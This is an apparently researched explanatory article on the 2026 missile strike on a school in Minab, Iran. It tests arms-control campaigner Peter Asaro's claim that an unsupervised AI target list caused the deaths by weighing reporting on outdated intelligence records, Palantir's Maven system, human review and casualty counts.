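# Peter Asaro, arms-control campaigners and the Minab school strike

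## The strike, the scholar and the campaign

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began their war against Iran, missiles wrecked the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. The strike killed 156 people, most of them children. The county prosecutor settled on that total in April, but other counts differ. Journalists, human rights groups and a UN mission have since traced the missiles to the United States.

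The strike soon became part of the debate over artificial intelligence in war because the US military was using AI tools to sort intelligence data during the campaign. In November 2026 Peter Asaro, a philosopher who has worked against autonomous weapons since 2009, said that an unsupervised AI target list had led to the deaths of more than 150 children at the school. A target list contains the places or people a military has nominated for attack, with the data that justify each entry. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons cite Minab as a reason to require human control over lethal targeting.

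### The morning of the strike

28 February was a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian school week. Reports of attacks elsewhere in the country appeared online before 10 a.m., according to Human Rights Watch (2026), and the school's staff began phoning parents to fetch their children. Many pupils came from villages outside the town. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites a resident who said that the principals and teachers stayed to get the children out, and that most of them died.

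The evidence suggests that the strike happened about half an hour later than 10:45, the time Iranian officials gave. A satellite image shows the building intact at 10:23, and the first video of the attack appeared on social media at 11:47. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, collected accounts that narrow this range. An injured teacher placed the first hit at around 11:16, an Iranian news report gave 11:20, and a mother remembered getting a call from the school at 11.

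Forensic Architecture, a research group in London that reconstructs attacks from images, also put the attack at about 11:20. Its assistant director of research, Samaneh Moafi, described the sequence in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”*. Nine strikes landed within a minute and a half. The first landed 130 metres from the school, and the fourth hit it ten seconds later. A nine-year-old boy playing in the yard ran to his classroom at the first explosion and died there.

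Bellingcat's open-source investigators reached nearly the same order of events from video. *Two Waves of Bombing* analysed each explosion visible in the footage and found that the fourth impact, fourteen seconds into one video, appeared to hit the area immediately around the school. The investigators were more cautious about what that missile hit, because another building stood only about 100 metres from the school and they could not tell the two apart in the footage.

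It is less clear how many missiles hit the school itself. The injured teacher saw one rocket strike the school steps and a second strike the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal moved a group of pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second bomb hit that area. Iran's education ministry said there were three hits. An eleven-year-old survivor remembered the first missile breaking the windows and the second bringing down the corridor, which would also fit a near miss followed by a direct hit. Airwars concludes that at least two missiles hit the school and the pharmacy beside it.

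Between about 12:30 and 1:15 p.m., people filmed families and aid workers pulling children from the rubble, and by about 1:45 Iranian news channels were reporting an attack on a girls' school. A second wave of missiles then hit the neighbourhood while rescuers were still there. Moafi thinks US forces had ample time between the waves to reassess what they had hit.

### The school and the base next to it

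The school stood beside a compound of the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that Iran maintains alongside its regular military. Amnesty International identifies the occupant as a missile brigade responsible for coastal defence. The school site was once part of the compound. A satellite image from October 2013 shows the building that later became the school inside the compound's outer wall, with raised guard posts and a controlled entrance. An image from 28 October 2016 shows new walls separating the northeast corner from the rest of the compound, and three gates serving that corner.

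Human Rights Watch reviewed about 40 public satellite images from the past 25 years and dated the inner wall more precisely, to between February and September 2016. The new street entrance had no security post. Two watchtowers less than 50 metres from the school disappeared in the same year. Forensic Architecture puts the removal of the last military features a little earlier, by October 2015. By any of these estimates, a wall had separated the school from the base for more than nine years when the missiles struck.

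Amnesty could not establish when the building became a school. A representative of Iran's teachers' unions told the organisation that the building had earlier been the compound's command headquarters. Forensic Architecture says it had been a school for over a decade, so lessons may have begun there before the wall went up.

The school's history after the wall was built is well documented. The courtyard had the lines of a football pitch by August 2017. By 2018 the walls were blue and pink, to distinguish the boys' school from the girls'. An image from 1 December 2025 shows people in front of the building. The school could also be identified without satellite images, because it had kept a public website for years, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Forensic Architecture used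 photographs and videos from the website, some of them only weeks old, to build a digital model of every classroom. It found no hidden room that could have served another purpose. Human Rights Watch also found no sign of military use, although the internet blackout in Iran kept its researchers from speaking to witnesses directly.

By 2026 the compound had a mix of uses, including a medical clinic that the IRGC navy had opened in January 2025 behind its own wall. A missile went through the clinic's roof. The attackers' nearest target in the compound was about 74 metres from the school.

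### Tracing the missiles to the United States

Both the United States and Israel were bombing Iran that morning, and neither claimed the strike. President Trump blamed Iran. The first evidence against that explanation was the pattern of damage. Human Rights Watch found that munitions had directly struck at least eight structures across the site, and probably ten, and that several had entered through the roof, leaving small round holes. A stray rocket, or a guided missile with a broken guidance system, would not hit one building after another. NPR's review of commercial satellite images, in Michigan Public's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026), also pointed to a precision strike on the military complex, which may have hit the school because of outdated targeting information.

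That left the Israeli and US air campaigns as possible sources of the strike. The Israeli military told Human Rights Watch that it was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed on 2 March that the US Navy fired Tomahawk missiles in southern Iran on the day of the strike. Two days later, he showed reporters a map of struck locations that included Minab. Human Rights Watch still did not say who was responsible when it published on 7 March.

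The next day Iran's Mehr News Agency released a video of a missile hitting the compound. Jeffrey Lewis, a professor of global security at Middlebury College, told GBH (2026) that the missile appeared consistent with a Tomahawk, a US-made cruise missile that flies to coordinates people have given it. He said the poor picture made a precise identification difficult. CBS News reported that a former Pentagon adviser on precision warfare and a munitions expert who had verified the footage for Bellingcat both called it a Tomahawk. Another analyst pointed out that Iran, Israel and the Gulf states don't own any Tomahawks.

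The missile in the video hits another building in the compound, probably the clinic, and smoke is already rising from the direction of the school. Amnesty International said that this missile did not strike the school and that it could not verify whether a similar one had. GBH took the filmed strike to have come shortly after the school was hit, but Forensic Architecture later placed the visible Tomahawks in the second wave, hours after the children died. The footage therefore identifies who was attacking the compound that day, but who hit the school has to be inferred.

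Iran's state broadcaster released photographs of missile fragments on 9 March. Experts for the New York Times and CNN found parts consistent with a Tomahawk, but TIME (2026) could not verify where the fragments had been collected, which limits their value as evidence.

The inference is still strong. The school was hit in the middle of a rapid series of accurate hits on the base next door, and it would be an odd coincidence if a second military had fired only that one. On 11 March the New York Times reported that the US military's own investigators had made a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and had relied on outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited that report as grounds for reform. Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks too, though no US official has offered evidence of this, and later that images of the fragments might be AI-generated.

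AP (2026) reported that by 1 July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the Pentagon's findings. According to Airwars, the most it had said publicly was that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on an IRGC base. On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strike, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that the mission also concluded that the Tomahawk had been aimed at the school.

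### Weapons that select targets and software that proposes them

Discussions of who or what chose a missile's aim point involve two kinds of technology that people often confuse.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person decides to launch it, and usually where and when, but nobody approves the particular vehicle or person it hits. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that came down on a field near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier. They killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die in this way. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area, he said.

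A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or other options for people to approve. The leading US example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines surveillance and intelligence data. Planners choose which datasets the platform draws on, as the legal researcher Marta Bo explains in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). The software then produces recommendations, which officers accept or reject, and a crew fires an ordinary weapon at any target they accept. Maven also helps move strikes through the chain of command for approval, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

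Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign in Iran, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He named no products, and he insisted that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That statement describes decision support, but it leaves out how long the humans look and what they look at. If a person approves every proposal unread, the software is in much the same position as the drones over Bakhmut. How close a military comes to that in practice has to be established from the facts of each strike.

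On the public evidence, the Minab missiles were not autonomous weapons, since people choose a Tomahawk's target. If AI contributed to the deaths, it did so earlier, when a person or software added the building to a target list. In late March, Chatham House could still find no confirmation of whether AI had helped plan or carry out the strike.

### Asaro, ICRAC and the talks in Geneva

Asaro is Professor of Media Studies at The New School, a university in New York. He trained in philosophy and computer science and has a doctorate in the history, philosophy and sociology of science from the University of Illinois. His publications, listed on The New School's *Peter Asaro* page, include a 2012 article on banning autonomous lethal systems, as well as work on the labour of drone operators and on the design of ethical interfaces for people who control machines remotely. He has therefore long studied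 the people who are supposed to supervise machines from a screen. He is an advocate as well as a scholar, and his published biographies do not suggest that he has inside knowledge of US targeting.

In September 2009, Asaro and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield. It is a non-governmental group of experts in robotics, law, ethics and related fields. ICRAC lists him as its chair, while his university calls him co-chair. In the group's founding text, *Mission Statement*, Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2009) proposed that states discuss a ban on armed autonomous systems, arguing that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people.

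Asaro gave the fullest recent statement of his reasons in a speech at the United Nations on 13 May 2025. In *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, Asaro (2025) argued that a commander who weighs civilian deaths against a military gain is comparing values that are not quantities. He argued that a programmer who assigns numbers to these values does so arbitrarily, and that one who lets an algorithm learn them from data has given up responsibility for them. He concluded, "Any life lost by the decision of an algorithm is, by definition, taken arbitrarily."

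Asaro did allow that, under regulation and human supervision, a weapon might autonomously target things that are military by nature, such as military vehicles and installations. But he held that it must never target civilian objects, even ones that an enemy has put to military use. The Minab strike shows how much this distinction depends on data, because a record that still placed the school inside the naval base would have made it a permitted target.

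ICRAC co-founded Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The main forum for such a treaty has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement under which a group of government experts has been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened there on 16 November 2026, and governments had to decide whether to begin negotiating binding rules.

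## What Asaro said about Minab

Asaro's November statement about the AI target list and the children of Minab is available only in paraphrase. No transcript or recording has turned up, so his exact words, the date and the occasion are uncertain. He could plausibly have made it at the CCW conference in Geneva, which ran from 16 to 21 November. But neither NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), from the opening day, nor NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), from the last, mentions Asaro or Minab. Their examples come from the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan.

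Without the text, it would be unfair to hold Asaro to every word, because a paraphrase can easily drop a "probably" or shorten "people, most of them children" to "children". But the claim is specific enough to check, and it goes well beyond what he said in the spring.

### His comments in March

Asaro spoke to the news agency AFP in the first week of the war, in an interview that Malay Mail (2026) published on 6 March. AFP introduced him as an academic and vice chair of Stop Killer Robots. He thought the United States and Israel had likely used AI to identify targets in Iran, because the planning phase seemed to have been very short and the number of targets was large. He said software can produce long target lists much faster than people can.

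This was a reasonable inference about the campaign as a whole, but it is weak evidence about any one target. Naval bases don't move, and a military that has watched a country for decades may have a file on each one long before a war begins. There seems to have been such a file on the Minab site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, describes an intelligence analyst who noticed changes there years before the strike. Even though the campaign was fast, it could therefore have drawn on slow work that people had done much earlier.

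Asaro also discussed the people who were supposed to check the lists. He told AFP that the ethical and legal question was "to what degree are those humans actually reviewing the specific targets" and verifying that they are lawful. He raised this as an open question about the whole campaign and did not say that nobody had reviewed the targets.

He also offered an explanation for the school in particular. An algorithm using old data, he suggested in March, had probably taken the building for part of the naval compound, and he asked who would be responsible if something went wrong. The Lemkin Institute, a group that works to prevent genocide, reports his view in similar terms, as a suggestion that flawed AI targeting was the likely explanation. It adds that the mechanism behind the strike was still unclear at the time. (The institute is a poor guide to the details of the attack, which it dates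 to 1 March, a day late.)

The part of this explanation about old data has held up well. On 11 March, people familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building had been on a US target list and that the military may have mistaken it for a military site (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The preliminary finding about outdated targeting data became public the same day. But an old record can mislead a person as easily as an algorithm, so these reports did not settle whether a person or an algorithm had made the mistake. Two days later, The Independent still put a question mark after "AI" in its headline, *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026).

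### From a likely explanation to a statement of fact

By November, Asaro's earlier qualifications were missing, at least from the paraphrase. In March he had thought it likely that AI was identifying targets somewhere in Iran. He had also asked how closely people were reviewing targets, and said an algorithm had "probably" confused the school with the base. In the November paraphrase, AI had produced the list that led to the strike on the school, the list was unsupervised, and the algorithm had caused the deaths.

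He had more evidence by then. In September Bloomberg published an investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review of the strike. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Erfan's (2026) summary of the investigation for his political newsletter, the investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. This is much better evidence that AI played a role than the speed of the campaign, since it comes from people who had worked on the military's own inquiry.

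The finding is also weaker than Asaro's claim. It treats AI as one of several contributing factors, and "overreliance" implies that people were involved and relied on the software too much. Erfan's headline, in which the Pentagon "blames AI", omits the other factors his article lists.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says it is unclear whether AI played a role in the strike on the school, but its next sentence describes the school as having been added to an AI-generated target list. If that description is right, AI did play a role, and the only open question is how much it mattered.

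### Four claims in one sentence

Asaro's November statement combines four claims:

- More than 150 children died at the school.
- AI made the target list that included the school.
- Nobody supervised that list.
- The list caused the deaths.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the next. Software might have made the list and a person then checked it badly. Or people might have put the school on a list years ago, in which case poor supervision would be an entirely human failure.

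The claim that AI made the list could mean at least two things. Software might have examined images or other intelligence and proposed the building as a new target. Or it might have given higher priority for attack to an existing entry in a database that people had compiled. In the second case, the mistake would already have been in the database, and the software would have passed it on faster than a person could. Asaro's explanation in March, that an algorithm worked from old data, fits either.

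"Unsupervised" is also ambiguous. Asaro is plainly concerned with human oversight, not the machine-learning sense of training on data that people have not labelled. Taken strictly, the word could mean that nobody looked at the entry for the school between the software's proposal and the launch. Admiral Cooper's statement that humans always make the final decision, if accurate, contradicts this. Asaro could also mean, more loosely, that officers approved the target without checking whether it was still military, which Cooper's statement does not rule out.

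The causal claim is the hardest to test because it depends on what would have happened without AI. If planners working without it would have read the same outdated record and chosen the same building, then the AI list was part of the process that killed the children, but they would have died anyway. If a slower process would have given an analyst time to look at a recent image and see a school, the claim is much stronger. There may also have been failures that had little to do with AI. The Los Angeles Times report, as The Decoder summarises it, emphasises the analyst's missed note and computer systems that did not exchange information.

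Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, complain that the debate has centred on a narrow question, whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target. Asaro suggested roughly this in March. His November claim also covers the people who should have been checking, so it could be partly right even if the software never misidentified anything.

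### How many children died

The public record can settle only one part of the claim, the number of victims. Published totals fell during the spring and have barely changed since. In the first two weeks, Iranian state media and Iran's ambassador to the United Nations both reported at least 175 dead. By late March Iran's figure was 168, and Amnesty International USA's *U.S. Responsible for Killing Over 100 Children in Iran School Attack* (2026) used the same number. In April the county prosecutor gave a total of 156. Iranian officials said at the time that the dead included at least 120 children and that 95 people were wounded, according to Common Dreams, an American news site. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) lowered Amnesty's total in June.

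| Source | Date in 2026 | All dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | 11 March | at least 175 | "many" |
| Amnesty International USA | 23 March | 168 | more than 100 |
| Iran's figure, in Chatham House | 27 March | at least 168 | most |
| Amnesty International USA | 25 June | more than 150 | 120 |
| Woodcock and Dorsey | 17 July | at least 157 | 120 |
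| Bloomberg, in Erfan | September | more than 150 | at least 123 |
| Airwars | 8 October | at least 157 | "vast majority" |

Several of these seven sources probably rely on the same Iranian officials, so they are not seven independent counts. The most useful check is by Airwars, whose researchers went through dozens of sources to identify the victims by name. They rebuilt family trees to group siblings and link children to parents who had also died. They arrived at a minimum of 157, one more than the prosecutor. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* notes that the group has published the names and ages, so others can check who was a child.

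It is less clear why the early totals were too high. Officials often overcount in the first days after such an attack, when they work from hospital reports and lists of missing people, and the number comes down as they match bodies to names. That may have happened in Minab.

On any of the later counts, "more than 150" matches the total number of victims but is too high for the number of children. The number of staff killed makes this fairly certain. Woodcock and Dorsey report that at least 26 of the 157 dead were staff, so at most 131 were children, and the actual number is lower because parents also died. Even the early total of 175 would leave at most 149 children after subtracting the staff. The best estimate is 120 to 123 children, a little over three-quarters of the dead, which makes Asaro's figure too high by at least a fifth.

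Like Asaro, other sources confuse the categories of victims. Truthdig's *Release the Minab Report* refers to the killing of 168 children in its headline, but its text gives a toll of as many as 175 people, most of them girls, and a confirmed Iranian count of around 155. The Lemkin Institute counts more than 170 "schoolgirls and staff", which leaves out the boys and the parents. Others describe the victims correctly but use an old total. In November, *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026), by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, still gave the toll as at least 168 people.

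Asaro's number, by contrast, is up to date. It matches the wording Amnesty had used since June, "more than 150 people, including 120 children", but without the words "people, including 120". Either he or whoever paraphrased him could have dropped them. An accurate version would say that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children.

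## How the school came to be on the target list

A building usually enters a US intelligence database years before anyone attacks it. It becomes a missile's aim point only after officers have nominated it, matched it with a weapon and approved the strike. Whether AI "made the list" at Minab depends on where in this process the software was used.

The most likely explanation of the evidence is that people correctly recorded the site as military at the time and nobody changed the record when the building became a school. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, then probably helped carry that record into the plan for 28 February. One news report goes further and says Maven recommended the site.

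### What Maven and Claude do

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than trained analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's imagery. According to Democracy Now!, Google was an early partner but left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and Palantir took over.

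Maven now does much more than recognise objects in pictures. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the current system at a Palantir conference on 12 March, and Michael Klare reported his remarks for the Arms Control Association. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data in one display, replacing eight or nine separate systems. An officer can select a target on the screen, and the software then proposes a unit to strike it, a weapon and a line of attack.

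Maven's image recognition can find objects nobody had recorded, such as a missile launcher that moved overnight, and the software can also rank sites already on file. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military's AI is mostly designed for unknown or moving targets, rather than known, fixed ones such as a naval compound that has stood in the same place for decades.

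One widely repeated statistic about Maven has little bearing on Minab, because nobody has reported that image recognition found the school. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that in 2024 Maven's algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow.

Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, became part of the system in late 2024, according to Klare. Accounts of its role differ. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but doesn't directly create targets. Klare says that commanders can use the combined system to list targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. The Decoder makes the largest claim,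 that Claude inside Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

These accounts could all be true. If an officer asks for every missile battery in a province and Claude helps search the files and summarise the results, one reporter might describe that as reading documents and another as suggesting targets. But if a site was already in the files, the suggestion would be only as accurate as the site's record.

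There is good evidence that the military used Claude in the Iran campaign, even though President Trump had told federal agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported this use within days, according to Fortune (2026). None of this reporting connects Claude to the school's entry on the target list. Early coverage focused mainly on whether a chatbot chose the school, but there is still no public evidence that one did.

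### From a database record to a missile

The process starts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy sites. Analysts enter what they learn from images and other intelligence, still largely by hand. Each record has an identifying number, a code for the type of target, and an agency responsible for keeping it current. For Minab, that agency was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (CENTCOM), a person familiar with the process told the Washington Post, whose story The Philadelphia Inquirer carried.

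People briefed on the military's inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA's coding still labelled the school building a military target when the agency passed it to CENTCOM. The kind of target is less clear. One of the Post's sources said the building had been identified as a factory. Another knew that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but didn't know whether US officials had mistaken the school for it. The compound may have had several records, or one vague record that people remembered differently.

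The target record is probably old. The essay *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* assumes that analysts gave the whole compound a single number while the building that became the school was still inside the compound's wall. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* infers from satellite images that the compound entered the database well over ten years ago. Neither is based on the record itself. If both are right, people created the record before Project Maven existed, and it was out of date by late 2016, when a wall already separated the building from the base.

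The military had a chance to correct the entry. The analyst whose missed note the Los Angeles Times reported had flagged the changes in 2019, but in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. According to The Decoder's summary, other staff reviewed the building several times and nobody updated the entry. A source told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes, but that the findings never reached the database. This may be the same episode as the analyst's missed note.

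Outdated records were a known problem. The database dates from the 1980s, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, so there was less reason to re-examine a naval compound in Minab.

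Planners use Maven when they start turning such records into a campaign. It takes in the available intelligence and suggests targets with coordinates and priorities. The Post reported that it did this while the military was preparing to attack Iran. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. That expectation makes sense only if the Minab file was in Maven or the staff believed it was.

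Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature that rechecks the intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. If Maven had no such check in February, some officers were relying on a safeguard that did not exist.

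Officers next nominate a site for attack and legal advisers review it, which turns a database record into an entry on a target list. Former military officials told Albergotti that the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate" target, meaning one selected in advance, and that it had probably been on a CENTCOM list built up over decades. A former senior defence official told the Post much the same, and warned against assuming that Maven was involved.

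Others describe a more hurried process. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and the Post's sources didn't know whether the school was among them. According to Common Dreams, CNN's sources said that senior officials put proposed targets on a strike list shortly before the attack despite messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Senator Tim Kaine wrote in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school had been on "lists of verified targets" (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026). The school could therefore have been nominated at any time from decades to days before the strike.

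Planners then match the target with a weapon. Maven can propose the weapon and calculate the fuel, but a Tomahawk also needs exact coordinates. CENTCOM officers created those coordinates from outdated DIA information, according to The New York Times and a CNN report published by KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The Post reported that Maven issued precise coordinates, but it was describing the campaign as a whole. Both accounts would be accurate if an officer accepted coordinates that the software had offered.

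Reuters found that the school and at least six buildings in the compound were the only places hit within five kilometres between 28 February and 2 March, and took this as a sign that the attackers had specifically targeted them, according to its analysis carried by The Business Standard. Someone had to divide the compound into separate aim points, probably while looking at an image of it, because a record for the whole compound isn't enough to aim a missile at one building in its corner. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the walls were already painted and the football pitch was in place. Nobody has explained publicly who set the aim point on the school, when they did it, or whether Maven proposed it.

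Finally, a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves the target, and staff write the orders that tell units what to hit. In the Minab case, the material given to the commander described a military facility. Nobody has publicly named the officer who approved the target. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). His belief is consistent with Pentagon policy, which requires humans to select all targets, according to Defense One (2026).

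Software can also take over much of the work between approval and firing. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan, who wrote *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* for the defence publisher Janes, about trials in which a soldier approved a target on a phone or tablet and the system connected the sensor to the weapon. There is no sign that this happened at Minab, and it would not explain the error, because the building was already on the target list by that stage.

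### What came out, and from whom

Almost everything known about the target list comes from anonymous sources, some closer to the inquiry than others. The evidence about AI changed between March and September.

The Post's story of 11 March is the one most likely to leave readers thinking that AI put the school on the list. Its reporters spoke to more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel, some of whom said that the school building was on a US target list. The story also says that Maven identified the targets for the campaign, but none of the people quoted said that Maven had identified this building. One source said that there had initially been "some confusion on why it was on the target list", which would be an odd thing to say if a Maven recommendation had obviously put it there.

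The New York Times published its account the same day, drawing on people briefed on the military's preliminary findings. It is the fullest public description of CENTCOM's early assessment. Investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, but officials thought that unlikely and described the strike as the result of a common human error in wartime. The investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached CENTCOM, whether the DIA had anything newer, or why nobody had double-checked.

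A formal investigation followed. A US official told NPR that it would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to the people who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target (Air Force Times).

In an Arms Control Association article in May, Klare describes an AI-generated target list and attributes the description to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment. He adds that the school went onto the list "without adequate human supervision". Of the published accounts, this is the closest to Asaro's statement in November about an unsupervised AI list, and Asaro may have relied on it or on something derived from it. But The New York Times, which reported the preliminary findings in detail, mentioned no such list, and Klare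 also quotes the officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Unless Klare had another source for the assessment, his account is weak evidence that the school was on an AI-generated list.

By July, CNN had shifted attention to the commanders. In its report, carried on the website of the California television station KEYT, sources said that senior officers bypassed warnings in critical databases about badly outdated intelligence. Two of the sources said the officers had done so for "expediency". This also bears on the role of software, because it is evidence that some military systems were producing the right kind of warning.

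Bloomberg's investigation of 19 September has the best sources on the subject. In it, officials from the Pentagon's internal review listed overreliance on AI alongside old data and staff cuts. According to Erfan's summary, Maven helped staff build and vet proposed target lists in minutes instead of hours. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Russian-language report for the Ukrainian magazine Focus, also lists outdated data, satellite images and Maven together. Only EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

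That detail could settle much of the argument, but it rests on one short article about Petraeus. It is plausible, because recommending targets is one of Maven's main functions and the officials' complaint about overreliance suggests that the software was used to some extent on the Minab file. But "recommended" would also be accurate if Maven had only ranked an old database record near the top of a list.

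### Did AI make the list?

The evidence is against the idea that image-recognition software misidentified the building as a naval facility. The DIA had labelled the building as military before CENTCOM received the data, and the compound's record was probably older than Maven. Recent pictures also showed a playground at the site. Software could still have classified it as a base, but it would be a strange coincidence for that error to match the one in the database exactly.

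The claim holds up better if "the list" means the one that planners assembled for the campaign. The Post reported that Maven suggested and ranked targets for that list, and Maven may have recommended the school. Asaro could then fairly call it an AI target list, just as someone might call a search engine's shortlist an AI shortlist even though people wrote every document on it. It would still be misleading to say that AI created the entry for the school.

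Another possibility, which the phrase "AI target list" obscures, is that Maven made a difference by failing to remove the school. The corrected information existed in a tool that was not connected to the target database, and the school had a website. Software that compared the target record with either source could have stopped the strike, and some officers apparently thought Maven did this kind of checking. If so, their trust in Maven would have contributed to the deaths even if it had added nothing to the list.

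### The case for blaming the database

The best-known argument against blaming AI is Baker's (2026) *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, published in The Guardian on 26 March. It argues that large language models had nothing to do with the targeting and that choices people made over many years led to the deaths. According to Briefly's digest of the same title, the essay's central point is that a military database still listed the building as a military facility after it had become a school.

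According to the digest, Baker identifies Maven as the targeting system the military actually used, but he isn't defending it. As Longreads (2026) summarises the essay, he thinks the fuss about Claude hid a more serious problem, which is the military's effort to shorten the "kill chain", the steps between detecting something and destroying it. People designed that process to remove human decisions, which left more room for error. He and Asaro are closer on this point than they appear in the headlines. Both worry about people approving what a fast system puts in front of them, though they differ on whether to call the cause AI.

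The strongest support for Baker is that the US military made a similar mistake without any of this software. In 1999 the CIA used old maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin". The New York Times compared the two strikes in its report on Minab.

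But Belgrade shows only that old data can cause such a strike without AI, so AI may still have contributed this time. Baker also wrote six months before Bloomberg's investigation, when the public evidence was mostly officials saying that technology was unlikely to be the cause. The later finding about overreliance on AI makes "nothing to do with it" too strong if the claim covers Maven as well as language models.

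Albergotti argues, more boldly, that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented it. That may be true of a system designed to make those checks, but the system the military had in February did not prevent the strike. In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that CENTCOM had expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the strike. The change suggests that commanders also think software can catch such errors, but it is not evidence that Maven was harmless in February.

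All these sources have interests. Officials who favour more AI would rather blame an old database, and a company that sells targeting software would rather blame its customer's data. Staff who lost colleagues to the cuts have reason to stress the cuts. The interest of Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, is harder to identify. He told the Post that the biggest challenge for such a system is feeding it current and accurate data. If so, AI and stale data are not entirely separate explanations, because a system that ranks targets from stale data will quickly recommend outdated ones.

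### Records that would decide it

The accounts imply different targeting records. If software identified the building by itself, there should be no record of it as a target before Maven proposed it. If Maven retrieved an existing record and moved it up the list, the record should be old but the decision to attack recent. If the school would have been hit anyway, it should appear on lists planners drew up before they had Maven.

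| Record | Software identified the building | Software brought up an old record | Planners would have chosen it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of the DIA entry | No entry before Maven's proposal | Old entry that nobody corrected | Old entry that nobody corrected |
| Earlier war plans for Iran | School building absent | Building absent, or low in priority | Building already marked for attack |
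| Maven's logs for Minab | A detection in an image | A database record, ranked high | No recommendation, or one made after an officer's nomination |
| Origin of the missile coordinates | Software, from an image | Software or officers, from the old record | Officers, from DIA data |

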